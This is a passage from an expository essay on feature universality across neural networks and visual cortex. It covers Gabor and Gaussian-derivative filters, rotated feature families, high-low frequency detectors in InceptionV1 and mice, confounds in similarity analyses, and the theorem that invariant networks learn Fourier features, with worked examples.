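The absolute value of this function has twice as much variance across the edge as along it. The ratios for the two learned filters are 2.08 and 2.05. When Lindeberg and colleagues replaced the learned filters with idealized ones of this kind, the network classified ImageNet photographs almost as accurately as before.

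A Gaussian derivative is a limiting case of the Gabor function. A Gabor function with an edge at its centre contains the factor $\sin(2\pi fx)$, which is close to $2\pi fx$ across the window when the window is much narrower than one period of the wave. Rescaling then gives the formula above. In this limit, Ringach's measure $n_x$ goes to zero, the opposite extreme from a harmonic of the shift group. The ConvNeXt edge detectors thus fit the Gabor formula best in the limit where it no longer contains a repeating wave.

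This makes the harmonic explanation less natural for these filters, but the evidence is limited. A filter seven pixels wide has little room for several stripes, and most depthwise filters receive the outputs of earlier layers rather than the image. Searching for the smallest adequate set also discards rare shapes. Babaiee and colleagues propose more broadly that the same few filters emerge regardless of data set, architecture or depth. The success of eight filters in one network only partly supports this claim.

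### Families of rotated copies

Deeper in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found families of units in which each unit detects a transformed copy of the same pattern. Ten units detect curves, each at a different orientation. Circle detectors come in many sizes, usually in different layers, and colour detectors come in many hues. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirror-image pairs become more common, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right.

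*Zoom In* describes checking that the curve detectors form a family by rotating images that activate one of them. As that detector's response fades, the detector for the next orientation begins to respond. Together, the ten detectors cover all orientations. Rotating the image therefore moves the activity from one detector to another, which is equivariance as defined earlier.

But equivariance of this kind does not require sinusoids. Let $R$ rotate an image by 36 degrees, take any template $w$, and give the ten units the weights $w_j=R^jw$. Since rotating two images together leaves their dot product unchanged,

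$$w_j\cdot(Rx)=w_{j-1}\cdot x.$$

After the rotation, each unit responds as its neighbour did before. On a pixel grid this is only approximately true, because the rotated pixels do not line up exactly with the original ones. The result does not depend on the shape of $w$, so a curve, a corner or random noise would all give an equivariant family.

Harmonics can still be computed from the ten responses. Rotation shifts the responses around a ring, so their weighted sums with weights $\cos(2\pi jk/10)$ and $\sin(2\pi jk/10)$ are harmonics of the ten rotations. But each InceptionV1 unit represents one orientation, which is a single position on the ring. The two centred edge detectors in ConvNeXt are closer to a harmonic. If $g_x$ and $g_y$ are their ideal forms, an edge detector at any angle $\theta$ is $\cos\theta\,g_x+\sin\theta\,g_y$, so no third filter is needed. Rotating the image mixes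 the two responses through a $2\times2$ rotation matrix. Both arrangements are equivariant to rotation, so equivariance alone does not determine which one a network learns.

InceptionV1 achieves invariance by pooling over such families. For example, one unit combines detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads and responds to both. As in Hubel and Wiesel's scheme for complex cells, the individual detectors don't need a harmonic shape.

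Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which they forced half the units to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. It classified images very poorly because they made no effort to tune it, but it learned analogues of many of InceptionV1's feature families, including curve detectors and object boundary detectors. Imposing the symmetry changed these features little, which suggests that the symmetry determines how the copies are related, while the images and the task determine what each copy detects.

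Some families do not correspond to a group. A few lack a copy that one would expect, and others vary in ways that one cannot freely combine and undo, such as long-snouted and short-snouted versions of the same dog head. These families suggest a broader cause, which is that photographs contain the same thing in several versions and detecting each version helps with classification. Rotations and reflections would then be the cases where the versions form a group.

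### High-low frequency detectors

Neuroscientists knew about Gabor filters before anyone looked for them in networks. A feature that researchers first noticed in a network and only later compared with the brain is a better test of universality, because knowledge of the brain did not guide their search.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in the mixed3a layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to fine texture on one side of its receptive field and coarse or smooth patterns on the other. Typical examples are a microphone's metal mesh or a hummingbird's feathers against a blurred background. The researchers confirmed this with artificial images that varied the orientation of the boundary and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

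The weights show that a high-low frequency detector combines input from two groups of units in the preceding layers, one that detects high frequencies in general and one that detects low frequencies. The first group excites the detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, and the second group does the reverse. The next layer uses these detectors mainly to detect object boundaries. Eight of the 20 units most strongly connected to the family detect boundaries of some kind, and they often ignore which side has the finer texture.

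AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 all contain similar detectors, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network. AlexNet trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet also contains some candidate detectors. This is good evidence that different convolutional networks develop the feature when they train on photographs. Symmetry could explain this, but so could the way cameras blur whatever is out of focus, which makes blur a useful clue to where an object ends.

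### Bipartite invariance in mice

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something similar in mice. They extended the method of Walker, Sinz and colleagues, which finds the one image that most excites each neuron. For each neuron, they found 20 images that differed from one another as much as possible while the model still predicted at least 85% of the maximal response. The 20 images share the features the neuron needs to respond strongly and differ in features that can change without weakening its response much.

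The models learned from responses to 5,100 photographs. The median correlation between predicted and measured responses, corrected for noise, was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice. In recordings from 500 neurons in eight mice, the generated images evoked on average 75% of the response to the most exciting image, somewhat less than the model had predicted.

Many neurons had a receptive field with two parts. In one part, the neuron required a particular pattern in a particular place, while in the other it responded to different crops of the same texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. To test it, they built images from a fixed part and a shifting texture, which evoked 86% of the response to the original 20 images. Images made entirely of shifting texture evoked only 31%.

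The two parts also differed in spatial frequency. In about three quarters of the neurons, the shifting part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. The researchers then gave their model images of birds with the bird and the background replaced by gratings. For 99% of the neurons, the best image contained a boundary between two gratings. The gratings differed in frequency alone for 39% of the neurons, in orientation alone for 22%, and in both for 38%. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a single grating. These preferences are the model's predictions, and the researchers did not test them with recordings.

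These mouse neurons and the units in InceptionV1 both often prefer a fine texture next to a coarse one, and both may help to find object boundaries. But Ding and colleagues compare them only in words and report no measure of similarity between the two populations. The contrast in frequency defines the InceptionV1 family, whereas many of the mouse neurons respond to differences in orientation, and some reverse the usual preference for finer detail on one side. The April 2025 preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, suggested in its abstract that "universal visual representations" govern both kinds of system. The published abstract omits this, and the published discussion says only that the feature may be common to both.

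The parallel is worth taking seriously partly because the mouse research did not begin as a search for it. In a 2022 conference abstract, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, Ding and colleagues described the tolerance to shifts within one part of the field without mentioning high-low frequency detectors. A convolutional network generated the images, so its biases might have shaped them. However, the researchers obtained similar images with a different model architecture and a different generation method, and recordings showed that the images excite real neurons.

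The finding is awkward for the symmetry account in two ways. The tolerance covers only part of the receptive field, so it is not invariance to shifts of the whole image. And the part that tolerates shifts responds most to a texture, which need not be a sinusoid. Pooling could produce such a neuron, and Ding and colleagues found some support for pooling in a data set that maps both the activity and the wiring of one mouse's visual cortex. Neurons tended to be more tolerant than the neurons that sent them signals. On the researchers' scale, where a simulated simple cell scores 0 and a complex cell 1, the average rise from sending to receiving neuron was 0.16, compared with 0.14 for pairs that lay close enough to connect but did not. The difference is small and is based on only 19 sending neurons.

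### Predicting neural responses

Most of the comparisons so far depend on looking at pictures of features or fitting formulas to them. Researchers found the families in InceptionV1 by visual comparison, but people easily notice stripes and overlook less familiar patterns. Fitted formulas give numbers that others can check, but a good fit may reveal little about what a neuron detects, as with the round fields that Gabor functions fit well.

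A third method predicts neurons' responses from a network's activity. Researchers show the same images to an animal and a network, fit each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activities of the network's units, and test the fit on new images. Networks trained to classify photographs predict responses in the visual cortex fairly well.

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that a network can predict the brain's responses well without sharing its mechanism. Many properties vary together in photographs. Suppose a neuron responds to an object's shape and a network unit responds to its texture, and their responses have a correlation of 0.9 across the test images. The unit then predicts 81% of the variance in the neuron's responses, although it does not detect shape. If an experimenter varies shape and texture independently,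 the prediction fails completely. Bowers and colleagues therefore want experiments that change one property at a time, and they list many findings from psychology that networks do not reproduce.

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with replies. Golan and colleagues replied that neural networks are a language for stating many hypotheses, so the failure of particular networks does not count against the whole approach. DiCarlo and colleagues argued that a science of vision needs models that accept any image and a common way to evaluate them. Both replies defend networks as models, but neither removes the problem for claims of universality, which concern the features that existing networks have already learned. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about universality among networks but call the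 extent of the correspondence with brains controversial.

The mouse experiments partly meet the demand for controlled tests, since the researchers designed images to probe a neuron's tolerance and then measured its response. But their networks were trained on the neurons' own responses, so the results show that a network can imitate the cortex, but not whether one trained only to classify images would develop the same features.

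On the four-pixel ring, a linear prediction score also would not show whether a network's linear units were sinusoids or single pixels. The four Fourier coefficients are weighted sums of the four pixel values, and vice versa, so a regression free to choose any weights makes exactly the same predictions from either set.

### Similarity matrices

A fourth method compares similarity matrices and doesn't require fitting weights. For each pair of images, researchers take the dot product of the two lists of responses and enter it in a matrix. They build one matrix for a brain and one for a network, or one for each of two networks, and compare them. Reordering the units or rotating the responses as a whole doesn't change the dot products, so neither affects the comparison.

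This method cannot distinguish linear pixel units from linear Fourier units either, as long as the waves have equal norm. The images $(5,1,2,1)$ and $(1,5,1,2)$ have the dot product $5+5+2+2=14$. Their coefficients on the normalized waves are $(4.5,\,3/\sqrt2,\,0,\,2.5)$ and $(4.5,\,0,\,3/\sqrt2,\,-2.5)$, whose dot product is also $20.25-6.25=14$.

The opposite error is also possible. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026), Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that two codes can be equally useful and still have different similarity matrices. Their simplest example has four neurons that encode a direction $x$ on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, starting at an angle $\varphi$:

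$$h_i(x)=\max\bigl(0,\cos(x-\theta_i)\bigr),\qquad \theta_i=\varphi+90^\circ(i-1).$$

Each neuron responds to half the circle. One can read out the direction $x$ exactly for any choice of $\varphi$, because $h_1-h_3=\cos(x-\varphi)$ and $h_2-h_4=\sin(x-\varphi)$ together determine $x$.

Now present the directions 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If $\varphi=0$, each direction activates only the neuron that prefers it, so different directions have no active neuron in common. If $\varphi=45^\circ$, each direction falls midway between two preferred directions and activates both neurons at $1/\sqrt2$. Neighbouring directions then share one active neuron, which gives them a similarity of $\tfrac12$. The two matrices are

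$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&0&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&1&\tfrac12&0\\0&\tfrac12&1&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&0&\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For angles between 0 and 90 degrees, the similarity of neighbouring directions is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$. Someone comparing two animals with these codes might conclude that one keeps the directions separate and the other mixes them, although the codes differ only in the first neuron's position on the circle.

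Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the matrix stays the same under such a change only if the change acts on the list of responses as a rotation or reflection. The rectification in the example, which sets negative responses to zero, prevents this. A code made of the two harmonics $\cos(x-\varphi)$ and $\sin(x-\varphi)$ meets the condition, since the similarity of $x$ and $x'$ is $\cos(x-x')$ for every $\varphi$. Similarity matrices are therefore most reliable for the kind of code that the symmetry account predicts and less reliable for populations of local detectors, such as simple cells or curve detectors.

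The effect should shrink when many broadly tuned neurons cover the circle, because the sum over neurons then approaches an integral that does not depend on $\varphi$. But Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the effect beyond the four-neuron example, in networks trained to encode images. They also showed that continued training can make a sparse code drift, which changes the network's similarity matrix over time.

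These confounds affect claims of convergence in general. Simon and colleagues review evidence that different networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow larger and perform better, even between image and text networks. They add that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the chosen measure.

Whether a difference between matrices matters also depends on the task. The proof that rotated codes are equally useful assumes that all directions occur equally often and that the task treats them alike. The second assumption fails for an animal that needs to recognize the vertical more accurately than other orientations, so the position of the four neurons could matter for that animal.

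## The theorem that invariant networks learn Fourier features

The claim that invariance is enough to produce harmonics rests on a proof that Marchetti and colleagues published at the 2024 Conference on Learning Theory. They showed that if a network of a suitable form gives the same output for every transformed copy of its input, each unit's weights follow a harmonic of the group. The result covers every finite group, including those whose elements do not commute, such as the symmetries of the triangle. Many ordinary networks do not have the suitable form, which limits how much the result explains.

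### Two conditions on the network

Let the input $x$ assign a number to each element of the group, just as an image on a ring assigns a brightness to each position. Let $W$ be all the weights, with a complex vector $W_i$ for each unit, and let $\varphi(W,x)$ be the network's output.

The network has unitary symmetries if its function determines its weights up to a phase. More exactly, if the weights $W$ and $W'$ give the same output for every input, and $W_i$ and $W_i'$ have the same length for every $i$, then each $W_i$ must equal $u_iW_i'$ for some complex number $u_i$ of magnitude one. A unit with output $|\sum_j w_jx_j|^2$ meets this condition. Multiplying its weights by a complex number of magnitude one, such as the imaginary unit $i$, leaves every output the same, while any other change that preserves their length alters the output for some input. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026)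 restates the theorem for mathematicians outside the field and makes this condition part of the description of the networks. That is a fair reading, because the theorem's conclusion depends mostly on this condition.

The network must also have the adjunction property:

$$\varphi(W,g\cdot x)=\varphi(g^{-1}\cdot W,x).$$

In any network whose first layer takes dot products with the input, transforming the input has the same effect as transforming the weights the opposite way. For example, shifting an image one place to the right changes its dot product with a filter exactly as shifting the filter one place to the left would.

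### The proof

Take a group whose elements commute, and suppose that the output is invariant and no $W_i$ is zero. Since $\varphi(W,g\cdot x)=\varphi(W,x)$ for every input, the adjunction property implies that the transformed weights $g\cdot W$ compute the same function as $W$. Transforming a weight vector only rearranges its entries, so its length stays the same. Unitary symmetry then supplies, for each unit and each $g$, a number $\rho_i(g)$ of magnitude one such that

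$$g\cdot W_i=\rho_i(g)\,W_i.$$

Transforming by $h$ and then by $g$ multiplies the weights $W_i$ by $\rho_i(g)\rho_i(h)$. This is the same as transforming once by $gh$, which multiplies them by $\rho_i(gh)$. Since $W_i$ is not zero, $\rho_i(gh)=\rho_i(g)\rho_i(h)$. The factors combine in the same way as the group elements, so they form a representation, which is irreducible because each factor is a single number.

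The entry of $g\cdot W_i$ at the identity element is $W_i(g^{-1})$, so $W_i(g^{-1})=\rho_i(g)\,W_i(1)$. Every weight is therefore the weight at the identity multiplied by a value of the harmonic. On the four-pixel ring, the possible weights are the four waves in the earlier table of eigenvectors, up to a constant factor.

If the group elements do not commute, each unit has a square weight matrix for every element, and $\rho_i(g)$ becomes a unitary matrix. The proof then requires each unit's weight matrices to span the space of all matrices of their size. This assumption lets us cancel $W_i$ in the composition step. It also ensures that no smaller block stays fixed under all the factors, so the representation is irreducible.

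Several units could still have the same harmonic. In a corollary, Marchetti and colleagues also require that $W^\dagger W=|G|\,I$, where $|G|$ is the number of group elements and $W^\dagger$ is the conjugate transpose of $W$. This makes the weights of different units orthogonal, and together they preserve all information about the input. Each harmonic then occurs exactly once, and $W$ is the group's complete Fourier transform, apart from a separate factor for each harmonic. For the triangle, two units have single numbers as weights and one has $2\times2$ matrices, and $1^2+1^2+2^2=6$ is the number of symmetries.

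The theorem does not determine which harmonic a unit has. Marchetti and colleagues illustrate it with a logistic regressor, a single unit that passes $|\sum_j w_jx_j|$ through an S-shaped function. For a ring of $d$ pixels, they give the invariant weights as a multiple of $e^{-2\pi ig/d}$, which completes one cycle around the ring, but the theorem allows $e^{-2\pi ikg/d}$ for any whole number $k$. The vector $(1,-1,1,-1)$ completes two cycles on a four-pixel ring. Shifting it by one pixel only flips its sign, which does not change the absolute value of the weighted sum.

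### Complex cells and single neurons

The simplest networks with unitary symmetries consist of units with the output $|\sum_j w_jx_j|^2$. If the weights are $a_j+ib_j$ and the input is real, this output is

$$\Bigl(\sum_j a_jx_j\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_j b_jx_j\Bigr)^2.$$

When the weights follow a harmonic, $a$ and $b$ are waves of the same frequency a quarter of a cycle apart. Marchetti and colleagues note that Adelson and Bergen used the same squared magnitude in a 1985 model of motion perception. This energy model, which became the standard model of complex cells, adds the squared outputs of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, so that as a stripe moves, one squared output rises while the other falls.

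The invariant unit on the four-pixel ring, with weights $(1,i,-1,-i)$, worked in the same way. That unit is exactly invariant, but a complex cell modelled with Gabor functions is not, because a stripe can move out of the window.

For a single unit with some other activation function, Marchetti and colleagues require that the activation function's output at zero differ from its output at every other number near zero. The unit's function then determines which small inputs have a dot product of zero with the weights. These inputs are perpendicular to the weight vector, so they determine it up to a complex factor.

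Marchetti and colleagues point out that common activation functions satisfy this requirement when they act on the absolute value of a complex dot product. Examples are the S-shaped sigmoid and the leaky ReLU, which passes positive values and shrinks negative ones. The result would be much less interesting without the absolute value, because a sigmoid of a real dot product gives a different output for every value. Such a unit can only be invariant if shifting the image leaves the dot product the same, which requires all the weights to be equal. The theorem still holds in that case, since a constant vector is a harmonic, but this harmonic has no stripes.

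A trained network is also unlikely to be exactly invariant, so Marchetti and colleagues bound how far the weights can stray when invariance is only approximate. For example, a unit might have the squared output above and a weight vector of length one. If, on inputs of length one, no transformation changes the output by more than 1% of its largest value, then each transformed weight vector is within about 0.10 of a phase multiple of the original. If the output can change by 10%, this limit rises to about 0.32. The weights can thus deviate noticeably from a harmonic even when the output is fairly stable.

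### The power spectrum and the bispectrum

A network of energy units, one for each harmonic, computes the power spectrum. The Fourier coefficients of a signal on a ring of $n$ pixels are

$$\hat x_k=\sum_j x_j\,e^{-2\pi ijk/n},$$

and the power spectrum is the list of their squared magnitudes. On the four-pixel ring, the signal $(4,1,0,2)$ has the coefficients $7$, $4+i$, $1$ and $4-i$, so its power spectrum is $(49,17,1,17)$. A shift multiplies each coefficient by a number of magnitude one and leaves this list unchanged.

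Mirroring a real signal also leaves its power spectrum unchanged. The mirror image $(4,2,0,1)$ has the coefficients $7$, $4-i$, $1$ and $4+i$ and therefore the same power spectrum, although no shift turns one signal into the other. The power spectrum discards the phase of every coefficient, including the relations between phases that survive a shift. These relations matter a great deal in images. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* associates amplitudes with pairwise correlations between pixels, and phases with edges and higher-order statistics. Simple networks trained to classify images relied on amplitudes at first and used phases later.

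The bispectrum keeps the relations between phases by multiplying three coefficients:

$$B_{j,k}=\hat x_j\,\hat x_k\,\overline{\hat x_{j+k}},$$

where the bar denotes the complex conjugate and $j+k$ wraps round at $n$. Shifting the signal multiplies the first two coefficients by phases whose product equals the phase on the third, and the conjugate cancels them. For the signal above, $B_{1,1}=(4+i)^2\cdot1=15+8i$. For its mirror image, $B_{1,1}=(4-i)^2\cdot1=15-8i$, so this term tells the two apart.

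Marchetti and colleagues give a short proof that the bispectrum determines a real signal up to shifts, provided that none of the signal's Fourier coefficients is zero. We can check this by hand in the example. Other terms of the bispectrum give $\hat x_0=7$, $|\hat x_1|^2=17$ and $|\hat x_2|^2=1$. Since the signal is real, $\hat x_2$ must be $1$ or $-1$. If it is $1$, then $\hat x_1^2=15+8i$ and $\hat x_1$ is $4+i$ or $-4-i$. If it is $-1$, then $\hat x_1^2=-15-8i$ and $\hat x_1$ is $1-4i$ or $-1+4i$. These four possibilities are the four shifts of the signal. An invariant is called complete if it takes the same value on two signals only when they are transformed copies of each other, as the bispectrum does here.

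Both constructions are special cases of what Marchetti and colleagues call spectral networks, which multiply any number of coefficients with one conjugate. They prove that these networks have unitary symmetries, so the theorem applies to them. In the doctoral thesis *A Group Theoretic Framework for Neural Computation*, Sanborn, the last author, treats the bispectrum as a third-order generalization of the energy model of complex cells. The mathematics gives no evidence that neurons compute such triple products, but the hypothesis is attractive because a complex cell that follows the energy model responds identically to some patterns and their mirror images.

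### Learning harmonics from transformed copies

The theorem grew out of an experiment. Sanborn, Shewmake and colleagues (2022), in *Bispectral Neural Networks*, trained networks that have the form of the bispectrum but no fixed group. Each output has the form

$$\beta_{ij}(x)=(W_ix)\,(W_jx)\,\overline{(W_i\odot W_j)x}$$

for a real input $x$, where $\odot$ multiplies two weight vectors entry by entry. If $W_i$ and $W_j$ are waves with $i$ and $j$ cycles, their entrywise product is a wave with $i+j$ cycles, and the formula gives the bispectrum. But the weights start out random.

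The network was trained on 100 patches of natural images, each 16 by 16 pixels, and transformed copies of them. Labels indicated which images were copies of the same patch but not which transformation connected them. The training objective rewarded similar outputs for copies of a patch. It also rewarded weights that made it possible to reconstruct the input, because otherwise the network could give every image the same output.

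The weights converged to two-dimensional Fourier waves for shifts that wrapped round the edges. For rotations, they resembled disk harmonics, patterns that vary sinusoidally with the angle around the centre. The learned invariance also held for handwritten digits, which were not used in training.

The theorem can account for only part of the rotated case. If we ignore the pixel grid, a rotation maps each ring of pixels around the centre onto itself. The same factor $\rho_i(g)$ multiplies the weights on all the rings, so a filter must complete the same number of cycles on each ring. The theorem doesn't constrain how the filter's amplitude and phase vary from ring to ring, so that variation must come from something else, perhaps the images or the reconstruction term. Marchetti and colleagues extend their results to such images as long as no transformation except the identity leaves a pixel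 in place. They leave open what happens when one does, as rotations do at the centre.

Sanborn and colleagues added a small classifier and tested it on randomly rotated digits. It classified 98.1% correctly, compared with 54.7% for a linear classifier and 98.3% to 99.3% for three networks that had some or all of the group built in. They then tested completeness by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network's output matched the output for a chosen digit. With the bispectral network, this always produced a rotated copy of that digit. With two of the more accurate networks, it often produced noise or an unrelated pattern.

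These results show that gradient-based training can find the harmonics, but the design of the network helped considerably. Sanborn and colleagues gave the network the form of a solution they knew existed, and the objective pushed the weights towards orthogonality, which the corollary assumes. An ordinary image classifier has neither aid.

### Recovering the group

Since the complete Fourier transform encodes how the group elements combine, one can read the group's multiplication table off the weights of an invariant network. Let $W(g)$ be the list of the weights that all units assign to the element $g$, scaled so that every weight at the identity is 1. For the four-pixel ring, up to a choice of sign in the exponent,

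$$W(1)=(1,i,-1,-i),\quad W(2)=(1,-1,1,-1),\quad W(3)=(1,-i,-1,i).$$

Multiplying the first two lists entry by entry gives the third, so a shift by one place and a shift by two places make a shift by three. In general, the method multiplies $W(g)$ and $W(h)$ entry by entry and finds the closest $W(l)$. With exact weights, the right element is at distance 0 and all others are at distance $\sqrt{2|G|}$, or about 2.8 for four elements. Because of this gap, the method can tolerate some error in the weights. Marchetti and colleagues prove that it still gives the correct table if the network is close enough to invariant and its weights are close enough to orthogonal.

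They tested the method on networks that compute a version of the power spectrum for general groups. The training data were pairs of a random signal $x$ and a transformed copy $g\cdot x$, with $g$ unknown. The networks recovered the correct tables for three groups: the shifts of a ring of six pixels ($C_6$), three independent on-off switches ($C_2\times C_2\times C_2$) and the symmetries of the triangle ($D_3$). They then added noise to the transformed copies and trained 20 networks at each noise level. Most runs recovered the table up to a noise standard deviation of about 0.5, half the standard deviation of the signal's entries. Beyond a critical noise level, recovery failed quickly.

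This experiment separates the learner's invariance from symmetry in the data, which is very hard to do with photographs. The entries of the random signals were independent and had equal variance, so their covariance matrix was a multiple of the identity, and principal component analysis would not have favored a harmonic over a single pixel. Only the pairing of each signal with its transformed copy carried information about the group, and the network used it because the objective rewarded invariance.

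Marchetti and colleagues helped each network by giving it units of the sizes that its group requires. For a group with six elements, a $2\times2$ unit already implies that the group is not commutative. Sanborn and colleagues had earlier tested networks without this hint, on the three commutative groups with eight elements. All three groups require the same architecture, so only the data could distinguish them, and the trained weights reproduced each group's multiplication table exactly.

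### Real weights

Marchetti and colleagues list their reliance on complex weights as a limitation, since most networks have real ones. If a unit's weights are real, the factor $\rho_i(g)$ must be real too, and because it has magnitude one, it can only be $1$ or $-1$. Under the conditions of the theorem, a single real unit that is invariant to shifts can therefore have only constant weights or, if the number of pixels is even, weights that alternate in sign.

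Every other frequency takes a pair of real units. A remark in the proof covers this case by replacing the unitary factor with a real orthogonal matrix. If a pair with weights $a$ and $b$ adds up its squared responses, as in the energy model, invariance requires every shift to rotate or reflect the pair. Unless $a$ and $b$ are combinations of the constant and alternating patterns, they must then be a cosine and a sine of equal amplitude and the same frequency.

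The two units must have equal weight for the sum of their squared responses to stay the same after a shift. With the signal $(4,1,0,2)$, the squared responses of the one-cycle cosine and sine are 16 and 1, and after a shift they are 1 and 16. If the sine had twice the cosine's weight, the total would change from 18 to 33. A real-valued network has to learn this balance in training, but a complex unit has it built in, because the squared magnitude of a complex number weights its real and imaginary parts equally.

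### Pooling over shifted copies

More seriously, a network can be exactly invariant even if none of its weight vectors is a harmonic. For example, the filter $(1,-1,0,0)$, applied at all four positions on a ring of pixels, subtracts from each pixel the one to its right. The signal $(4,1,0,2)$ gives the responses $3$, $1$, $-2$ and $-2$, whose squares add up to 18. Shifting the signal only moves these responses round the ring, so the sum of their squares stays at 18. The same argument works for any filter, and for any activation function in place of the square.

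Marchetti and colleagues exclude this case in their result for deep networks. They assume a first layer of complex units with orthogonal weight vectors, an activation function $\sigma$ and real later layers. Close to the zero input, the later layers must reduce to a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs, plus a constant, with coefficients $a_i$ that are all different and not zero. The proof looks at how the output curves around the zero input. Provided that $\sigma$ itself curves suitably there, the second derivatives form a matrix proportional to

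$$\sum_i a_i\,W_i\otimes\overline{W_i},$$

where each term $W_i\otimes\overline{W_i}$ projects onto one weight vector. The weight vectors are eigenvectors of this matrix, with eigenvalues proportional to the $a_i$. If the eigenvalues differ, the function determines each weight vector up to a phase, as unitary symmetry requires.

If the eigenvalues are equal, any other orthogonal set of vectors in the same space gives the same matrix. Four single-pixel detectors are an example. Their weight vectors are orthogonal, unlike the overlapping shifts of $(1,-1,0,0)$, so only the condition on the coefficients excludes them. Their squared responses to $(4,1,0,2)$ add up to $16+1+0+4=21$. Normalized Fourier waves also give $(49+17+1+17)/4=21$. The two sums agree for every signal, so a network of pixel detectors and a network of Fourier waves compute the same function here.

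Marchetti and colleagues defend their condition as generic, since coefficients chosen at random would almost never be equal. But invariant networks are a special class, and many of them are invariant because their coefficients are equal. *The Selective G-Bispectrum and its Inversion* (2024) describes taking the average or maximum over the transformations as the common way to make group-equivariant convolutional networks invariant. An average gives every copy of a filter the same coefficient. The condition is also poorly suited to real weights, where the cosine and sine of a pair need equal coefficients. Applied unchanged to real units with squared outputs, it would exclude every invariant network except those made of constant and alternating patterns.

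In *A Classification of G-Invariant Shallow Neural Networks*, Agrawal and Ostrowski (2022) show how common the exception is by classifying all invariant networks with real weights, one hidden layer and the ordinary ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero. Every such network is a sum of basic networks, plus possible linear terms. In each basic network, the hidden units all have the same output coefficient, and their weight vectors are transformed copies of one vector, sometimes with flipped signs.

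For shifts of a ring of six pixels, there are six basic types of network. One has six hidden units, whose weights are the six shifts of a vector that can have almost any shape. Two others have a single hidden unit, with constant weights in one and alternating weights in the other, as the argument about real weights predicts. Agrawal and Ostrowski assumed only that the output is invariant, not that the hidden layer is equivariant, and derived the shifted copies with equal coefficients from that.

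The harmonics have not disappeared from these networks entirely. The filter $(1,-1,0,0)$ has the power spectrum $(0,2,4,2)$, and the sum of 18 is also

$$\tfrac14\,(0\cdot49+2\cdot17+4\cdot1+2\cdot17)=18.$$

Pooling the squared responses of any filter gives a weighted sum of the signal's power spectrum, with weights set by the filter. Invariance thus forces the function to depend on harmonics but leaves the filters free. The universality hypothesis, however, is about features, and two networks that pool squared responses could compute the same function with a local edge detector in one and sinusoids in the other.

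Pooling discards more than position. For example, the mirror image of the signal also gives 18. A bispectrum would lose less, but for a group with $|G|$ elements it has on the order of $|G|^2$ terms. *bispectrum* (Mathe, 2026) presents a software library that selects about $|G|$ of these terms, and compares this selection with five other pooling methods in equivariant networks. It did about as well as all of them on microscope images of tissue, and beat max pooling by five percentage points on three-dimensional scans of organs. A complete invariant can evidently help, but networks can also classify well without one, so optimizing for performance alone does not lead them to the bispectrum.

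### From invariance to training

The theorem implies that an invariant network of the right form has harmonic weights, but it doesn't describe how the network learns them or imply that training on a given task will make a network invariant. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) still call it an open question what features neural networks learn and how. They approach it by analysing how two-layer networks train when they start with very small weights. Each unit first turns towards a direction that would reduce the remaining error, and only then grows large enough to affect the output. Their analysis predicts which features appear and in what order.

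Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, apply this approach to networks that learn to multiply the elements of a finite group, which generalizes modular addition. The weights are real, which partly removes the earlier limitation. At each stage, the units whose weights are still small do best when they align with the real part of a single irreducible representation. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) likewise proves that gradient-based training leaves each unit with one representation.

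These results come closer than the 2024 theorem to explaining learned features, but in a different case. The correct product changes whenever one element changes, so a network that ignored transformations of a single input would fail at the task. The harmonics arise from the task's structure and the training dynamics, without the kind of invariance that the theorem assumes. The proof in *Sequential Group Composition* also needs vanishingly small initial weights, polynomial activation functions and training on all the data at once. Levine's list of open problems includes which representations a network will select under more usual conditions.

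Marchetti and colleagues suggested groupoids to address the original theory's lack of localized filters. They also said they did not know whether the theory covers attention, the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different positions.

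## Deriving local filters from invariance

The harmonics in Marchetti and colleagues' theorem extend across the whole input, whereas a simple cell responds to only a small patch of the visual field. Several theories derive local filters from the goal of invariance plus a further condition, but they differ in whether that condition follows from the goal or has to be assumed.

### Invariance from stored templates

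Poggio, Mutch and colleagues (2013), in *Does invariant recognition predict tuning of neurons in sensory cortex?*, propose that the purpose of the ventral stream, the chain of visual areas that supports object recognition, is to compute a signature for each image. The signature is a list of numbers that is unique to the object and stays the same when the object moves, turns or changes size. Anselmi and Poggio (2022), in *Representation Learning in Sensory Cortex*, argue that such a signature reduces the number of labelled examples needed for learning. If an object $p$ pixels wide can appear anywhere in a window $r$ times as wide, a linear classifier needs on the order of $r^2p^2$ labelled examples when it works from pixels, but only $p^2$ when it works from the signature, which is a hundred times fewer for $r=10$.

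The brain could compute the signature without knowing the object in advance. It would store a template, which can be an image of anything, together with its transformed copies. It would then take the dot product of each new image with every copy and keep only a summary of the results, such as their histogram, average or maximum. This is pooling over shifted copies, where simple cells store the copies and complex cells do the pooling, and it doesn't determine which filters to use. Anselmi and Poggio point out that randomly chosen templates work, and that the number needed to tell $N$ images apart grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

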